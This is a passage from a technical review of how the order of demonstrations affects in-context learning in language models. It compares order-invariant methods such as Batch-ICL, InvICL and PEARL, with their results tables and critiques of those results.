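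Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that injects a separate vector for each order and compares the results with the accuracy of the full prompts. Computing requirements are unlikely to be the reason, since a single modern graphics card could run the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model within a day. With twenty sets of reviews, 24 orders and 500 test reviews, the experiment would require 240,000 four-shot prompts, plus twice as many short prompts for each layer with an injected vector.

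## What happens when order dependence is removed

Several methods make a language model give the same or nearly the same answer for every order of its demonstrations. Researchers built them to make prompts more reliable, but they also work as experiments. If changing one part of the model removes the order effect, that part helps to cause it, and any loss of accuracy shows what the order-dependent processing was useful for.

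Some of these methods are invariant to order by construction. In the simplest version, the model encodes each demonstration alone and then combines the encodings symmetrically, so order can't affect the answer. Others keep the architecture and fine-tune the model with a penalty when its predictions differ across orders or when it does badly on the worst order. This training can shrink the order effect but doesn't guarantee that it disappears.

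### Why separate encoding works

Let g(d) be the encoding of demonstration d on its own, x the query, and F whatever the model computes from the query and the sum of the encodings. For any reordering π, the prediction f satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}f(d_{\pi(1)},\dots,d_{\pi(n)};x)&=F\Big(x,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(d_{\pi(i)})\Big)\\&=F\Big(x,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(d_i)\Big)\\&=f(d_1,\dots,d_n;x)\end{aligned}$$

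The two sums are equal because they have the same terms. The proof also covers attention, whose weighted average is a ratio of two such sums, as long as a demonstration's weight doesn't depend on its position.

The proof does not hold for an ordinary causal transformer. Each demonstration's encoding includes information from earlier demonstrations, so reordering changes the terms of the sum, and position numbers can change the weights. Blocking attention between demonstrations is therefore not enough to remove order dependence. When Wang and colleagues blocked it in Gemma-2 2B, later demonstrations still had larger weights.

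In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the mask and the position numbers separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) on tasks with plenty of data and tested it on tasks with little. The last column gives the share of predictions that change when the demonstrations are shuffled.

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Predictions that change |
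|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 25% |
| Position numbers restart in each demonstration | 38.4% | 30% |
| Order-free attention mask | 44.8% | 10% |
| Both | 45.1% | 0% |

In GPT-2, the causal mask causes most of the order effect. Chlon and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Qwen2.5-7B, but on a synthetic task. The models also handle position differently: GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, while Qwen2.5-7B rotates queries and keys.

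### One run per demonstration

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, split an n-shot prompt into n one-shot prompts. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model once for each demonstration, on a prompt with only that demonstration and the query.
2. At one chosen layer, average the last token's output over the n runs.
3. Run the query without demonstrations, replace the last token's output at that layer with the average, and let the remaining layers finish.

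With v(dᵢ, x) for the output of one run, the inserted vector is

$$\bar v(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(d_i,x)$$

Batch-ICL is almost the same as averaging n one-shot task vectors. The main difference is that each run contains the real query, not a dummy query. In late layers the average may therefore already contain the answer, which would make the method a vote among n one-shot prompts. That would explain why Batch-ICL keeps working in late layers, where Hendel and colleagues' task vectors stop working. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same cause.

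Every demonstration gets the same weight, which removes recency-label bias. Majority-label bias can remain. For example, if a prompt has three positive reviews and one negative review, the average still gives more weight to the positive label.

The next table gives accuracy with four demonstrations. The standard deviations in brackets are over ten random draws of demonstrations, so they don't measure the effect of order alone. MRPC tests whether two sentences are paraphrases.

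| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, Batch-ICL | Llama-2-13B, ordinary | Llama-2-13B, Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.9 (6.4) | 58.7 (9.2) | 63.8 (15.1) | 69.7 (11.4) |
| RTE | 53.0 (6.8) | 65.2 (1.9) | 78.1 (4.2) | 79.2 (3.5) |
| QNLI | 50.7 (1.8) | 52.4 (1.3) | 51.1 (2.5) | 56.7 (0.9) |
| AG News | 28.7 (3.8) | 29.3 (3.1) | 30.5 (6.3) | 31.4 (3.9) |
| MRPC | 40.5 (10.5) | 66.9 (0.5) | 52.4 (14.8) | 56.5 (0.6) |

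Batch-ICL scores higher in every row, but the ordinary prompts scored suspiciously low. Guessing would score 25% on AG News, and Zhao and colleagues got 44.6% from the much smaller GPT-2 1.5B without calibration. The format or the scoring probably lowered Llama-2's results. The largest gain, on MRPC, may not reflect better paraphrase detection. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would score close to 66.9%, with hardly any spread.

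Comparing Batch-ICL with every order of the same demonstrations is more relevant. On SST-2, it beat 60% to 90% of the orders, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations (two to five). So Batch-ICL usually beats a randomly chosen order, but with five demonstrations, a user who knew the best order would still do better with an ordinary prompt.

With four demonstrations, the method cut the running time on AG News from 697 to 513 seconds and memory use on the 13-billion-parameter model from 32.1 to 29.7 gigabytes. However, it needs about 300 labelled items to choose the layer, and Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid using such data.

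### Letting demonstrations inform each other without an order

Encoding each demonstration separately rules out contextualisation. Fang and colleagues designed InvICL to preserve it. They prove that, with a single copy of the demonstrations, only three attention patterns are invariant to their order: each demonstration attends to all of them, only to itself, or only to the others.

Two of these patterns leak labels when the model is trained to predict every demonstration's label. They let demonstrations attend to each other in both directions, so a label can reach its own prediction through another demonstration, and the model can copy it instead of learning the task. Only the pattern in which each demonstration attends only to itself avoids this.

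InvICL gets around the restriction by writing all the demonstrations twice:

| Part of the prompt | What it can attend to |
|---|---|
| First copy of a demonstration | Itself |
| Second copy of a demonstration | Itself and the first copies of all the others |
| Query | Itself and all the second copies |

Position numbers restart in every demonstration, so the second copy of "sing → sang" can use information from "put → put" wherever the two appear in the prompt. Its encoding depends on which other demonstrations are present, but not on their order. Reordering the demonstrations therefore rearranges the encodings without changing them, and the proof still holds. But information moves only one step. "Sing → sang" receives an encoding of "put → put" that was computed from that demonstration alone, so it includes no information from a third verb.

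The new mask requires fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues used a collection of 142 tasks, including text classification and question answering, with seven splits into training and test tasks. The table gives GPT-2 Large's average scores with eight demonstrations. PCW and SAICL are earlier methods that encode demonstrations separately, though SAICL also lets demonstrations attend to the query.

| Method | All test tasks | Test tasks from unseen domains |
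|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal prompt | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Full attention among demonstrations | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Separate encoding (PCW) | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| Separate encoding (SAICL) | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Batch-ICL | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

PCW and InvICL are the most useful pair to compare because the main thing InvICL adds is information from other demonstrations. InvICL scores 4.3 points higher than PCW on all tasks and 6.4 points higher on unseen domains. Writing the demonstrations twice doesn't explain the gap, since PCW with a doubled prompt reached 40.6 in the setting with little test data, compared with 45.1 for InvICL.

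InvICL's lead over ordinary prompts is less certain. Nearly three quarters of the gain on unseen domains comes from two of the seven divisions, and the gain was only 0.6 points in GPT-Neo 2.7B and 1.9 in Pythia 2.8B. The results suggest that a model can be fully invariant to order without losing accuracy, at least at this size, but they don't show that invariance brings a large benefit.

Batch-ICL's poor scores here contradict the results in its original paper. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best layer at which to insert the average and found that early layers don't work at all. Fang and colleagues always inserted it at the fifteenth layer, which may have been too early for GPT-2 Large's 36 layers.

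InvICL adds little computing time, with 22.0 milliseconds per prompt against 21.9. Doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised memory use by 14%.

A model built only for few-shot learning can drop the causal mask. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) defines a prediction as a function of a query and an unordered set of labelled examples. Its transformer reads each example and its label as one vector and lets all the vectors attend to one another. If the vectors carry no position information, the model is invariant to example order for the same reason as InvICL. Woerner and colleagues trained the model on images and report that it can also classify text and audio. But it relies on other networks to turn text into vectors, so their results are little evidence of what a language model would lose without its mask.

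### Training a causal model to ignore order

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) kept the causal mask and fine-tuned the model with two penalties, as they describe in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*. One compares a demonstration's hidden states early in the prompt with those that the original model gives the same demonstration in last place, and pulls the former towards the latter. The other acts on the last token. With hⱼ for its final hidden state under order j and h̄ for the average over m orders, the penalty is

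$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-\cos(h_j,\bar h)\big)$$

It is zero when the final states for all the orders point the same way.

Each query was tested with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders, and the majority vote was taken as the answer. Among the queries that the vote got right, those answered wrongly in at least one order are listed in the table as "unstable". SST-5 is a set of film reviews with five labels, QQP is the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and the last task is rounding numbers.

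| Model and dataset | Vote accuracy, before → after | Unstable queries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B, SST-5 | 50.1% → 51.8% | 56.6% → 15.9% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B, SST-5 | 49.1% → 50.5% | 60.5% → 17.1% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, QQP | 66.5% → 69.7% | 74.9% → 9.5% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B, QQP | 72.0% → 71.8% | 50.1% → 11.7% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, rounding | 20.5% → 20.8% | 35.3% → 9.9% |

Far fewer queries are unstable, but this measure exaggerates the problem because one bad order out of 20 is enough for a query to count as unstable. Accuracy hardly changes, but it is measured by majority vote, which already cancels much of the order effect. Accuracy with a single order would better measure what users gain.

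The penalty on the demonstrations' states accounts for much of the improvement. On its own, it cut the unstable share for the 7-billion-parameter model to 27.1% on SST-5 and 37.1% on QQP. This fits the idea that order matters partly because it changes how the model encodes each demonstration. However, fine-tuning changed the attention in every layer, so other effects could have contributed to the improvement.

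Both before and after fine-tuning, the causal mask prevents the hidden states of the first demonstration from depending on anything that follows it. The training therefore can't literally give a token access to information from later tokens, although Xiang and colleagues claim that it does. At most, the model learns to encode the first demonstration as if typical demonstrations had come before it.

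The improvement is also smaller with longer prompts. With 50 demonstrations instead of ten, the unstable share on SST-5 fell only from 64.3% to 38.5% in the smaller Llama. Once trained, the model needs no extra computation to answer a query.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, consider such training objectives hard to scale and train against the worst order instead. A small second network, with parameters φ, looks for an order Π of the demonstrations p that makes the language model fail. The language model, with parameters θ, learns to answer correctly anyway:

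$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;\ \Pi\cdot p,\ x,\ y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on query x with answer y. The small network assigns a positive score to each demonstration in each position, then rescales the rows and columns of this score matrix in turn until each sums to one. For two demonstrations with score rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the resulting probabilities are 2/3 for keeping their order and 1/3 for swapping. The network samples an order from these probabilities. PEARL needs this network only in training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model either.

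To show that the problem persists in newer models, Chen and colleagues searched every order of two to six demonstrations for Llama-3-8B on two tasks with free-text answers. They counted the attack on a query as successful if the worst order scored at least 50% below the average across orders. It succeeded on over half of the queries in one task and over 80% in the other.

Those rates are for the worst order the search finds, so they don't describe a typical user's risk. Six demonstrations can be arranged in 720 orders, and if each order had an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, at least one almost certainly would. The search also uses the correct answer to find the worst order, and an ordinary user doesn't have that answer.

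Chen and colleagues report that PEARL improved both average and worst-case performance on unseen tasks, with gains of 24% to 40% on prompts that were longer or had more demonstrations than in training. Because PEARL penalises only wrong answers, it does not directly constrain the hidden states. A model trained this way could still form a different task vector for each order, as long as each one led to the right answer.

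### Does invariance cost contextualisation?

A model can be wrong even when its output doesn't depend on demonstration order. In the invented three-shot example with two ambiguous verbs and one clear one, the model did the past-tense task only when the clear verb came last. Equal weights, as in Batch-ICL, would average the verbs' past-tense components of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 to about 0.47 in every order, and the model would then wrongly copy every time.

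Contextualisation can keep ambiguous demonstrations from diluting a clear one by making the clear one count for more, but in principle it isn't necessary. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds are a sum of terms that each depend on a single demonstration. Suppose "put → put" is equally probable under both tasks and "sing → sang" is 100 times as probable under past tense. Nine copies of "put → put" add nothing to the log-odds and one "sing → sang" adds 4.6, so past tense has a probability of 99%. Averaging instead of summing would give 0.46, or 61%. A model that encoded each demonstration alone could therefore resolve the ambiguity if its vectors carried the right evidence and it added them up without diluting them.

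Existing models evidently don't encode each demonstration separately, since Gemma-2 2B did much worse on mostly ambiguous prompts when Bakalova and colleagues cut the links between demonstrations. They didn't retrain the model afterwards, so the result shows that it relies on those links, but not how well a model could do with separate encoding.

Fine-tuned models, tested on ordinary tasks, show a smaller loss. Across all test tasks, PCW scored 3.8 points below ordinary prompts and SAICL 0.5 below, while InvICL, which restores some contextualisation, scored slightly above them. Batch-ICL's tests on Llama-2 showed no such loss, but their weak baselines could easily hide one. The benchmarks in these studies aren't built around ambiguous demonstrations, where the loss should be greatest. Running PCW and InvICL on past-tense prompts with ambiguous verbs would measure the loss in that case.

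Tests on linear regression gave similar results. Fang and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear function from up to 40 examples and then gave them longer prompts. InvICL did best, ordinary causal prompts came second, and separate encoding did worst. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of task, compared two invariant models: a transformer and DeepSet, a network that adds up separately encoded examples. The transformer did better on unfamiliar data.

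Fang and colleagues' theory treats each layer as one step of gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate based on its errors on the examples. Take y = wx with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the correct w is 2, and a step size of 0.1. If information passes between the examples, the model can recompute the errors at every layer, and the estimate goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. If each example is encoded alone, the model can't update the errors, so every layer adds the same amount and the estimate goes 1, 2, 3, 4. This construction uses hand-picked weights, and trained language models may work differently, but it shows how separate encoding can fail even when no example is ambiguous.

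### Averaging over orders

A simpler option leaves the model alone and averages task vectors over K orders of the same demonstrations:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v(\pi_k)$$

Averaging over several orders keeps each prompt intact, so the model can still use one demonstration to interpret another. Four random orders would roughly halve the variation due to order, and carefully chosen orders should do better. The four rotations of a four-shot prompt (1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123) put every demonstration in every position once, which cancels any effect of position alone. Adding the reverse of each rotation also puts every demonstration before every other one exactly half the time.

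Averaging task vectors over demonstration orders takes little compute because the resulting vector can be reused across queries. For 500 queries, averaging predictions over eight orders takes 4,000 runs of the full prompt. Averaging vectors takes eight such runs for each dummy query, plus 500 short runs with the vector inserted. However, inserting the vector is often less accurate than using the full prompt, and on some tasks this loss could exceed the gain from stability. If different orders produce vectors for different tasks, the average could also favour the wrong task.

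The evidence for this option is indirect. Jiang and colleagues found that averaged task vectors work better than single ones, but they averaged over different prompts, not only over orders. Zhang and colleagues come closer with a variant of Batch-ICL that feeds the average back into each one-shot run at the next layer and averages again. They argue that repeating this implicitly covers the different demonstration orders. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, ten rounds raised Llama-2-7B from 58.8% to 67.8% and Llama-2-13B from 70.2% to 76.3%, but on RTE extra rounds made almost no difference. The SST-2 gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each test item. The variant also encodes each demonstration without the others in context and combines them only at the last token, so it doesn't test whether averaging over real orders would keep the benefits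 of contextualisation.
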